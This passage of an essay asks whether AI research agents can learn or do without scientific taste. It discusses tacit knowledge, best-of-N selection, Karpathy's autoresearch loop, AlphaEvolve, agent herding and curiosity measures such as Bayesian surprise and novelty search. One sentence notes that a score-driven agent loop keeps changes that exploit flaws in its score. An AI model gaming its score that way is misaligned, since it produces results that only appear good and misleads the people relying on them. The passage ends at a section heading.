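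The obvious remedy is to try some of the rejected options. Air Street Press proposes that funders reserve a small part of each grant for the second choice. This is expensive for a two-year project, but automation makes it practical for quick experiments. A robot chemist in Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days, using earlier results to choose later ones, and found mixtures that worked six times as well as the starting ones, although its designers had already chosen the goal and the ingredients. AI agents could follow several approaches to a computational problem from the same starting point. This would show which approach worked best, but only among those that somebody had thought to include.

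### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The philosopher and former chemist Michael Polanyi gave a deeper reason to doubt that taste can be learned from papers. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognize a familiar face without being able to say how. Polanyi thought scientists recognize a good problem in a similar way, by sensing something hidden that they cannot yet describe. His argument, which is philosophical and supported by everyday examples, implies that great researchers could not give a complete list of their rules.

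In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) showed how much such knowledge matters in a laboratory. He studied attempts to copy a new gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. The device was no longer secret, and someone who had built one before could make a simple version in a few days. In 1971, he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and he later interviewed people at five North American laboratories that had helped to pass on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or the arrival of someone with experience.

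Even visitors missed crucial details because their hosts did not know which details mattered. In one case, success depended on a property of the transformer that people then considered insignificant. In another, a laboratory struggled to machine its electrodes to a precise mathematical shape, while an American group used pieces of aluminum banister rail. A journal had rejected the first paper on the laser because the referee did not find it particularly interesting, so the written record was also slow to show that the problem was worth working on.

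Collins argued that all knowledge has a tacit part, but the skill he documented was mostly in implementation. Some of the missing information could also have been written down. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles included enough detail to prove the achievement but too little for others to repeat it. A later article by other researchers gave scale drawings and part numbers. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins examined a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, which others took about 20 years to repeat. He suggested that a small addition to experimental reports could make results easier to reproduce.

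Polanyi's argument is also weaker against machine learning than against programming by hand. Software now learns to recognize faces, one of his own examples, from photographs, without anyone stating the rules. But the photographs contain the faces, whereas a paper usually leaves out the options the researchers rejected and their reasons. Reinhardt, in *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works*, compares training AI on papers and databases to learning surgery from textbooks without watching an operation.

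Some researchers are therefore trying to record the work itself. The New York Times (2026) described a biology laboratory where scientists wear head-mounted cameras and narrate their experiments so that AI can learn from them. Software projects already keep a partial record, because programmers save successive versions of their code. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu et al., 2026) used these versions to reconstruct 13,271 decisions from 599 machine-learning projects. Only about 4% of the papers it examined had a usable version history.

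They then asked a language model to predict a project's next decision from its first one to three decisions, and scored each prediction from 0 to 4 for similarity to what the researchers did. The model averaged 1.33 both with no help and with general lessons drawn from finished papers, but 1.62 with lessons drawn from the code histories. This supports the skeptics' claim that papers omit much of what guides research, but also shows that some of it can be recovered. The score rewards agreement with the researchers even when their decision was a mistake. The researchers later abandoned 11.5% of the recorded decisions, but every project in the collection produced a paper, so the histories include no complete failures.

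Human notebooks and code histories also often leave out the alternatives or justify a decision after the fact, as *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) points out. AI agents can save every step as they work, including rejected strategies and criticisms of them. But it is hard to decide which steps deserve credit, since a successful result doesn't reveal which earlier choices caused it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for mathematics research, identifies this as the main challenge in training on such records and suggests comparing attempts that began from the same point and ended differently. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) collected 15,792 agent records but found only 2,432 with steps suitable for training. Agent records are also a poor source of the tacit knowledge that Polanyi and Collins described, because they preserve the agents' judgment rather than that of the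 experienced scientists whose taste the agents lack.

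## The view that large-scale search can replace taste

Even if AI systems cannot learn taste, they might be able to automate research without it. People need taste partly because they can try so few ideas, but an AI system might try thousands and measure the results.

This view is usually inspired by *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, building researchers' own knowledge into systems repeatedly helped at first, but general methods that used far more computing power eventually did better. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Research taste could be another kind of human knowledge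 that computing power makes unnecessary.

The essay only partly supports this view, because Sutton named two methods that keep improving with more computing power, search and learning. The programs that mastered Go used both. They learned from playing against themselves to estimate how promising a position was, which is a kind of taste, so their success also supports the view that AI can learn taste from feedback. Chess and Go also have rules that determine who won, and most research has no equivalent.

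### When quantity makes up for judgment

A simple calculation shows how far a large number of ideas can compensate for weak judgment. Suppose the values of ideas follow a normal distribution, and measure each value in standard deviations above the average idea. A judge gives every idea a score, on the same kind of scale, and the scores correlate with the values at r. Then:

value = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise

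The noise is everything about an idea's value that the judge misses. It averages zero whatever the score, so it still averages zero for the idea with the highest score. If the judge picks the top-scoring idea out of N, this leaves:

expected value of the pick = r × (expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution)

The expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Multiplying by r gives the expected gain over an average idea, in standard deviations:

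| Ideas | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 4.86 |

A judge with r = 0.3 who picks from 1,000 ideas gains about 0.97, while a perfect judge who picks from only 10 gains 1.54. The weaker judge would need about four million ideas to gain as much, so generating more ideas is a poor way to make up for bad judgment.

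But the judge in this calculation can be an experiment instead of a person or a model reading proposals. If a system can test all 1,000 ideas and the test is accurate, r is close to 1 and the gain is about 3.24, twice what the perfect judge got from 10 ideas. The best argument for search is that an accurate test afterward can replace good judgment beforehand.

The argument is weaker when a system can test only a few of its ideas. Suppose it has 1,000 ideas and can test only 10, with perfect accuracy. If it picks the 10 at random, the best of them gains 1.54 on average. If the judge with r = 0.3 picks them, the best gains about 2.27. Random selection would need about 50 tests to do as well, so even weak taste cuts the number of experiments by about four-fifths. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered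 what would happen if their companies had 900 times as much intellectual labor. Their answers suggested that computing power for experiments would be the likely bottleneck.

How much judgment can help also depends on whether similar ideas have similar values. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that if every idea's value is an independent random draw, AI cannot help choose between them, and progress is limited by how many tests can be run. If the values follow a pattern, AI could learn it and skip most of the tests.

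Heavy-tailed values favor generating many ideas over judging a few well. Suppose the logarithm of value is normally distributed, the weak judge's scores correlate with this logarithm at 0.3, and the best 1% of ideas hold about three-quarters of the total value. The expected value of the weak judge's pick from 1,000 ideas is then 13 times that of the average idea, while the perfect judge's pick from 10 is worth 9 times the average. However, rare and enormous successes account for most of that 13. More than half the time, the weak judge's pick is worth less than a quarter of the average idea, so this strategy suits a laboratory that can make many attempts.

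### A search with an automatic score

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. freeCodeCamp describes the loop:

1. The agent reads instructions that a person has written and edits the training code to try a new idea.
2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It reads the resulting score.
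4. It keeps the change or undoes it, depending on the score.
5. It records the outcome and tries another idea, about twelve times an hour.

The score measures how well the model predicts text it did not see in training. Garry's List explains that the time limit and the choice of score make it fair to compare very different designs, including ones that split text into different pieces.

Karpathy let the agent run for two days. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent did 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Fewer than 3% of the ideas worked. That hardly matters when each experiment takes five minutes, though it would be a very poor record for a researcher who needed a week for each.

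The loop needs little taste because people have already made the choices that require it: the goal, the training text, the score, the time limit and the part of the code that the agent may change. Such a loop could have tuned how often the Swahili researcher's model read the text, but she would still have had to choose the question. She would also have had to notice that the training text contained the test's passages, because the loop keeps whatever raises the score, including changes that exploit a flaw in it. The five-minute limit also makes changes that help only in longer training look useless.

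AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in 2025, applies the same principle to more valuable code. Language models propose changes to programs, and automatic tests decide which versions survive. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists among AlphaEvolve's results a 23% speedup of an important piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models, and a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. The savings are large, and engineers had presumably worked hard on both problems before, but both problems already had a numerical measure to improve.

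Mathematics suits large-scale search because researchers can state problems precisely and check answers automatically. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform where many agents build on one another's solutions to open problems. Its designers began with mathematics for this reason.

Search has also worked on a question closer to ordinary research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments and outperformed human researchers. Search can therefore extend beyond tuning code, though people again chose the problem.

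A long search can get stuck even when it has a reliable way to score results, and the way the search is organized can matter as much as the amount of computing power. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often leveled off at very different scores, and that much more computing power did not close the gaps. Each run kept trying variations on a few similar solutions. The paper's remedy is to pause the search periodically and start several copies of the agent, each with the files produced so far but no memory of the conversation. After a fixed time, the search continues from the copy with the highest score. With the same total computing power, this method scored 66% higher on average than one continuous run and 44% higher than the best of several independent runs across 13 long research and engineering tasks.

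Some designers also add judgment to the search. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents discuss each other's proposals and discard weak ones before running any experiment. This makes sense when experiments are expensive, but it makes the search depend on the agents' taste again.

### Low-hanging fruit

Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, offer a model of what happens when such searches continue. They compare an optimization problem to an apple tree on which each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach the whole tree. Agents pick faster for the same money but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left is:

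apples left = λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and h and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples (λ = 0.6) and find them ten times as fast as people do (a = 1 and h = 0.1). With three units of money, agents alone leave 43% of the apples and people alone leave 74%. With ten units, the order has reversed:

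| How ten units are spent | Apples left |
|---|---|
| All on agents | 40% |
| All on people | 37% |
| 2.6 on agents, 7.4 on people | 21% |

Agents never get below 40%, however much money is spent on them. The best plan is to spend the first 2.6 units on agents and the rest on people, because after that point another unit spent on agents picks no more than a unit spent on people would. In this model, progress jumps when a new generation of agents arrives, then returns fall until a more capable generation can reach higher branches.

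As evidence, Cunningham and Shetty use a public competition to train a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, as fast as possible. Contestants had set 77 records since May 2024, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Muon, a new method developed by humans for adjusting a model's numbers during training, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two contributions from AI systems cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library, and the other combined two operations. Karpathy's agent likewise found mostly small adjustments to existing settings, and one of its supposed improvements was a change to the random starting point. Karpathy considered the gains real but not yet groundbreaking research.

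The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because they were working on a program that people had already improved many times. Large gains also do not always require deep ideas. One of the biggest human improvements, a 32% saving, came from combining techniques that other researchers had published.

The model also doesn't explain what would let agents reach higher apples. Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as any improvement that agents can find, so agents are limited to low apples by definition. They conjecture that agents are good at improving a solution step by step and worse at finding a very different one that would eventually be better. If so, choosing where to search still requires taste. The model leaves out this skill, since it assumes that finding one apple gives no information about where the others are. It also leaves out the possibility that a human discovery creates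 new low apples for agents to pick.

Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that in March 2026, agents could advance a well-studied optimization problem by as much as a professional could in about a week or, by another estimate, about a month. Running an agent twice would not double this progress, because the first run would already have made most of the easy improvements. Developers have released several more capable models since, so the current limit is probably higher.

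### When agents choose the same projects

Large-scale search works best when the attempts differ. The calculation above treated the N ideas as independent draws, but copies of one language model tend to produce similar ideas. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 ideas from language models, or about 200, were not duplicates. For a judge with r = 0.3, this reduces the expected gain from about 1.09 to 0.82. That loss is modest, but it is much greater if the system carries out all 4,000 ideas, because most of its experiments are then repeats. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes a similar point about research in general: a second team making the same discovery adds almost nothing, whereas a second factory making the same product doubles output.

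*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which Averroes Labs let 120 agents each pick a project in AI safety. The choices were as crowded as if the agents had divided evenly among about 60 projects. People spread out far more. When the same agents used a weighted random draw, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890.

The second figure can exceed the number of agents because measures of this kind usually reflect how often two agents make the same choice. The 120 agents form 7,140 pairs. If they choose at random among 60 equally likely projects, about 119 pairs will choose the same project, and the agents will cover about 52 projects in total. With 890 projects, about 8 pairs will choose the same one, and the agents will cover about 112.

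To make the draw, an agent divides its field into 5 to 10 options and lists two or three example projects under each. It weights each option by how much promising work it contains, then has a computer pick one at random according to the weights. The agent repeats this within the chosen option until it reaches a single question that it could test with a first experiment. The random draw was essential, since agents that only listed options and took their favorite did not choose clearly more varied questions than agents without help.

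The draw sometimes sends an agent to a project that it considers second-rate, and the researchers could not measure how much value is lost as a result. The best-of-N calculation suggests that the loss depends on how good the agent's judgment is. Out of 100 ideas, the one that a judge with r = 0.3 ranks first has an average value of 0.75, and the one it ranks tenth has an average value of 0.39. For a perfect judge, the figures are 2.51 and 1.31. An agent with weak taste therefore loses little by taking its tenth choice, and gains if other agents have already taken its first.

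Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, also found that 37,802 AI-generated ideas were more concentrated than human papers from the same areas.

Letting agents see one another's work does not reliably prevent this. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes while working on a program for reading XML files and still duplicated two pieces of work in 13 minutes. They first submitted nearly identical changes, with the same score, two minutes apart. One then posted a note claiming the next feature, but the other had last checked the notes before the note appeared and built the feature too. Sharing can even increase crowding. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), agents that could see which papers others had chosen to read concentrated on fewer papers, and papers that the experimenters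 had randomly labeled as popular kept a large advantage.

Coordination can still help if agents use it to divide the work. Anthropic had a group of agents look for security flaws in software, and the agents learned to specialize in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this approach will beat uncoordinated brute-force search. But adding agents has diminishing returns even when they cooperate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that ten times as many agents achieve only about as much as one agent working three to five times as long. The main advantage of a large group is that it finishes sooner.

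## Whether interestingness and novelty can be computed

A search can do without taste only if something else decides which findings to keep. In autoresearch, that was a score people had supplied beforehand. A system that explores without a fixed goal needs a general rule for what is worth exploring, and researchers have tried for decades to write one. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) note that early programs for discovering mathematics relied on hand-written rules of thumb, often hundreds of them. These rules brought some progress at first but were hard to extend to new areas. Later researchers looked for a single principle instead.

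### Compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that data are interesting while an observer is still learning to describe them more briefly. His agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever it finds one, it earns a reward:

reward = bits needed before − bits needed after

Both figures refer to the same data, and a bit is a single 0 or 1. Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 digits, each 0 or 1, from each of three sources:

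| Source | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros, as the agent already knows | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Flips of a fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A block of ten digits that keeps repeating, which the agent has just noticed | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |

The 20 bits are a rough allowance for an instruction such as "repeat 0 a thousand times". The repeating block needs a similar instruction plus its own ten digits. The coin flips have no pattern, so the agent can never shorten them. Once the agent has learned the repeating block, it earns nothing from another thousand digits of it either. Schmidhuber's own examples of boring data are what an agent sees when it sits in the dark or faces a screen of white noise.

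The rule fits some famous discoveries. Newton's law of gravity is short, and it shortens the description of a vast number of observations of falling objects. Einstein's general relativity allowed still shorter descriptions by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

One weakness of the reward is that it depends on the agent's skill at compression, because no general method can find the shortest description of every dataset. An agent with little skill will treat a hidden pattern as noise. A more serious weakness is that every saved bit counts equally. A pattern in a hospital's floor tiles could save more bits than a rule that predicts which patients with a rare disease will recover, because the hospital has more tiles than patients. Schmidhuber keeps curiosity separate from outside goals and assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help the agent reach them. Even if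 he is right, a researcher with one year to work still has to choose which pattern to look for.

### Bayesian surprise

Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measured surprise by how much data change an observer's beliefs. If the observer is weighing several hypotheses h, the usual formula is:

surprise = Σₕ P(h | data) × log₂[P(h | data) / P(h)]

P(h) is the probability the observer assigns to a hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(h | data) is the probability afterward. A doctor whose estimate that a drug works rises from 50% to 90% experiences 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits of surprise. A colleague whose estimate was 90% both before and after experiences none.

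Rarity alone doesn't affect the score. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips is extremely improbable, but it doesn't surprise someone already certain that the coin is fair. Noise and familiar facts therefore score zero, as they do under Schmidhuber's rule.

A measure of surprise depends on whose beliefs change. Most of a chemistry textbook would surprise someone who had never studied chemistry, but none of it would be a discovery. A system guided by its own surprise can therefore spend its time rediscovering what people already know.

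### Novelty search and the stepping-stone argument

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, rewarded difference alone. Their method, novelty search, gives each new behavior x a score equal to its average distance from the k most similar behaviors seen so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those nearest neighbors, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier behaviors that were novel when they appeared. The program makes altered copies of whatever scores highest, then repeats the process. It checks whether anything has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

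Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends that led close to the exit. They described each robot's behavior by where it finished. An ordinary search, which rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, got stuck in the dead ends and solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Choosing robots at random solved it in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39, because once some robots had finished in a dead end, it gave others little reward for finishing there too.

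Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for an ambitious goal often discards the stepping stones needed to reach it, because it keeps whatever looks closer to the goal and the stepping stones often do not resemble it. To escape from a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull, you first have to push your fingers together, which seems to trap them further. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less a measure of progress towards it helps in choosing the next step. On this view, a researcher should collect new and different results and see where they lead. Zachary's long-neglected study of a small group later became such a stepping stone for network science.

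One objection is that novelty gives little guidance when there are endless ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley found this themselves when they removed two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could then earn rewards by wandering to new spots in the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Goal-directed search solved it in 2 of 100, so the result doesn't show that pursuing an objective works better. But research is more like the open maze than the closed one, since there are always more pointless experiments that nobody has tried.

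Another objection is that the maze shows only the harm of a bad objective. The ordinary search measured distance to the exit in a straight line, through the walls. If it had measured distance along the corridors, the dead ends would not have looked promising. Some methods also get past such traps by splitting one goal into several, without explicitly rewarding novelty. Lehman and Stanley answer that designing a better objective requires knowing the stepping stones in advance, and nobody knows them for the most ambitious goals. Their argument is therefore persuasive for goals far beyond current knowledge but weak for problems where partial progress is easy to measure, such as making a program faster.

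Novelty search also needs some human taste, because a person decides which differences count as novel. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in very different places looked alike to the method, and it solved the closed maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

### Language models as judges of interest

Woolley and Stanley had a person watch a novelty search and pick out the behaviors that looked interesting. A language model can do this for millions of candidates, which is too many for a person. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argued that hand-made formulas for interestingness keep failing because a system learns to satisfy the formula without producing anything interesting. People often write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on their writing might already have a usable sense of what is interesting.

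OMNI chooses practice tasks for a reinforcement learning agent. It first favors tasks with high learning progress, meaning that the agent's success rate on them is changing. This measure is closely related to Schmidhuber's idea. OMNI then tells a language model which tasks the agent can already do and asks which of the other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI cuts the chance of practicing it by a factor of 1,000.

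In a simple game similar to Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. Agents that practiced tasks at random typically learned 3 of the interesting tasks. Agents whose tasks were chosen by learning progress alone learned 9, because they avoided impossible tasks, but they still spent time on boring ones. Agents trained with OMNI learned 14. They even learned more of the boring tasks, although they rarely practiced them.

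However, Zhang and colleagues had created the boring tasks by repeating, combining or rewording the interesting ones. The language model therefore only had to recognize redundancy, whereas a researcher choosing a project has to decide which of two quite different tasks is more worthwhile. The successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model invent tasks and write the code for them, and a judge compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive. This resembles novelty search with a language model in place of the distance formula.

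Mishra and colleagues tested more directly whether models find the same things interesting as people do. They had 63 people, recruited online, and 12 language models rate the same problems, which were based on school mathematics contests. The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the people were split into two halves, each half's average ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves. But there were only 18 problems, and the agreement may be partly superficial. The reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, rated interest almost exactly in line with difficulty, whereas people often found an easy problem interesting or a hard one dull.

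Models seem to need more help with research ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a survey that invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. A fairly small model trained on their ratings beat leading general models by up to 27%. This suggests the general models lacked part of the scientists' taste and that feedback could supply some of it. None of the models that generated the ideas spontaneously proposed that an effect did not exist, which human scientists do more freely.

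### Surprise as a guide to scientific hypotheses

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, used Bayesian surprise to let a system choose its own scientific hypotheses. It receives a dataset, for example on freshwater fish or mortgage lending, but no research question. It then repeats these steps:

1. A language model proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis about the result.
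2. The system asks a model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true.
3. AI agents write and run code to test it.
4. The system shows the model the results and asks another 30 times.
5. If the model's average belief has crossed 50%, the hypothesis counts as a surprise.
6. The system chooses which earlier hypothesis to follow up, favoring lines of inquiry that have produced many surprises but giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

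Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the test and 3 times out of 30 after it. The system pools the two sets of answers and adds one imaginary vote for each side. The belief falls from 25/32, or 78%, to 28/62, or 45%, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise. If the model had answered "true" 9 times after the test, the belief would have fallen only to 55% and the hypothesis would not have counted.

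In the human test, three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field rated each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. About 67% of the hypotheses that the system had found by Bayesian surprise also surprised the raters. Agarwal and colleagues then replaced the reward with the model's direct answers about whether a hypothesis was useful, interesting or surprising, and the rates were only 21%, 15% and 11%. Many systems use direct answers like these, including The AI Scientist, which writes whole papers. Measuring whether a model's beliefs change evidently works much better than asking it whether it is surprised.

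Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but recruited them online without requiring them to know the dataset's subject. The raters typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Still, the rate was 62% among those who said they were most familiar with the data, so a lack of subject knowledge probably doesn't explain the result.

Searching for surprising results also tends to turn up false ones. Suppose a system tests 500 unlikely hypotheses, of which 50 are true, using a test that detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly supports 5% of false ones. It will find about 40 true hypotheses and 22 false ones, so more than a third of its discoveries will be wrong even if all the code is correct. A scientist would want to test the most surprising findings again on new data before believing them.

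Another problem with the original system was that it compared each result with the model's initial beliefs, ignoring what it had found since, so it could earn a reward for nearly the same finding many times. In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), neuroscience experts judged that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses, and social science experts judged the same of 8 of 32. When the model was given the 25 most similar earlier findings before stating its belief, the number of surprises per 200 hypotheses fell from about 85 to 53.

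Correcting the reward this way did not improve the search by itself. Agarwal and colleagues also had to make the system skip hypotheses that earlier findings had largely settled, discard near-duplicates, and, as in novelty search, prefer candidates unlike anything it had tested. Together, these changes produced 31% more hypotheses that remained surprising in light of earlier findings. A language model's beliefs determined what counted as surprising, and no person checked whether the extra hypotheses were worth having.

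### Newness and importance

These rules can detect whether something is new to an observer and, in some cases, whether the observer can learn from it, but not whether it matters. In the AutoDiscovery study, the raters also scored how interesting each hypothesis was and whether knowing the answer would be useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, average interest was between 0.73 and 0.76 and average usefulness was between 0.78 and 0.80, whichever reward had guided the search. Choosing hypotheses by Bayesian surprise made them far more surprising to people but no more interesting or useful.

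Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to make good rewards. That may be part of the explanation, since scores from hurried raters who rate nearly everything highly provide little information. But surprise and importance would probably differ anyway, because a result's importance depends on what people could do with it and what other research it would make possible. Neither has to affect how much the result changes someone's beliefs. The Swahili researcher chose to study repeated text partly because the answer might apply to many other languages. An equally unexpected result about a quirk of one reading test would get the same surprise score, even if it applied to nothing else.

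A program could, in principle, weight each change in belief by the value of the decisions that depend on it. But someone would have to specify those decisions and how much is at stake in each, which is a large part of problem selection. Current proposals leave this work to people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes that a model score the interestingness of each round of automated psychology experiments, but people would still define the problem and decide what form a theory should take.

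## How much of scientific success is due to taste

Choosing problems badly would hold AI systems back more if much of scientific success comes from choosing well. Some scientists achieve far more than others, but the differences could come from technical skill, money, reputation or luck as well as taste.

### Why a few scientists publish so much

In 1926, Alfred Lotka reported that among 6,891 chemistry authors, the number who had published N papers over about ten years was roughly proportional to 1/N². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. Larger datasets are just as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for much of the total. According to *The Science of Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021), fewer than 1% of some 15 million scientists published at least one paper every year from 1996 to 2011, but that group wrote or co-wrote 42% of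 all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations. The gaps are much smaller in most competitions. At the 2016 Olympics, for example, the winner of the 100 meters finished less than 1% ahead of the runner-up.

William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor, offered an explanation in 1957. He had counted the publications of researchers at Bell Laboratories and at national laboratories such as Los Alamos, and found that most published little while a few published many times the average. He suggested that a researcher has to get past eight hurdles to produce a paper:

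1. find a good problem
2. make progress on it
3. recognize a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. persist in submitting the paper
8. make the changes that the journal wants

If the hurdles are independent, a researcher's output is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each one. Someone who is 50% more likely than a colleague to clear each of the eight hurdles would therefore produce 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 times as many papers, without being extraordinary at any of them.

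Finding the problem, recognizing the result and deciding when to stop all depend on taste. A 50% advantage at those three steps multiplies output by 3.4, and the same advantage at the other five multiplies it by 7.6. In this model, an AI system that was twice as good as a scientist at the other five steps, but only a quarter as good at the three that need taste, would produce half as many papers (2⁵ × 0.25³ = 0.5). Getting better at the other five could compensate only up to a point, because no chance of success can exceed 100%. But a scientist with good taste could take over the three weak steps, which is roughly how people and research agents divide the work now.

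Shockley's explanation fits the data, but so do others. Readers of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a blog post about the study, proposed in several comments that success breeds success, which Shockley had not considered. A researcher who publishes early gets more money and better students, and so publishes more. Wang and Barabási describe an experiment outside science that shows this process, in which researchers gave an award to randomly chosen members of a group of very active Wikipedia editors. The award raised the editors' median productivity by 60% compared with a control group. Twelve of them later received further awards from other editors, compared with two in the control group. Some of the gap in output between scientists could likewise have begun with luck.

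### Luck and a stable personal factor

Paper counts also say nothing about whether the papers were any good. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, instead studied citations to the work of 2,887 physicists who had been publishing for at least 20 years. They modeled a paper's impact, measured by its citations after ten years, as:

impact = Q × p

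Here p is the paper's potential, drawn at random from the same distribution for every scientist. Q is specific to the scientist and stays constant throughout a career. Three of the physicists, who had published about 100 papers each, had Q values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5. A paper with a potential of 5 would get about 50, 17 or 7 citations, depending on which of them wrote it.

The random part of the model reflects the finding that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in their sequence of papers. In a career of 50 papers, the first and the last each have a 2% chance of being the most cited. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citations among each physicist's papers, the timing of the most cited paper looked the same as in the real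 careers. They found the same pattern in six other fields, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports it for creative work more generally.

However, luck alone does not explain the careers. Physicists whose other papers were well cited also had more highly cited best papers. There would be almost no such relationship if every physicist drew from the same distribution of impact. Adding Q to the model reproduced the relationship.

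The fitted model makes it possible to compare luck with the personal factor. The variance of log p is 0.93, the variance of log Q is 0.21, and the two are uncorrelated. Q therefore accounts for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variation in log impact between single papers. But luck averages out over many papers. If each paper's luck is independent, Q's share of the differences between scientists' averages over n papers is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n):

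| Papers averaged | Share due to Q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 96% |

Q mostly decides how well a long career goes, even though luck mostly decides how well any one paper does. The calculation is only approximate, because luck on one paper may not be independent of luck on the next. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) agrees that Q explains differences between scientists but finds that a constant Q cannot explain how impact changes within a career.

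Writing more papers is a slow way to make up for a low Q. According to Sinatra and colleagues, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write about 100 papers to get one with 30 citations, while a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect the best of 100 papers to get 250 citations. Doubling the number of papers would add only about 7 citations to the low-Q physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the high-Q physicist's.

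### Why Q is not a measure of taste

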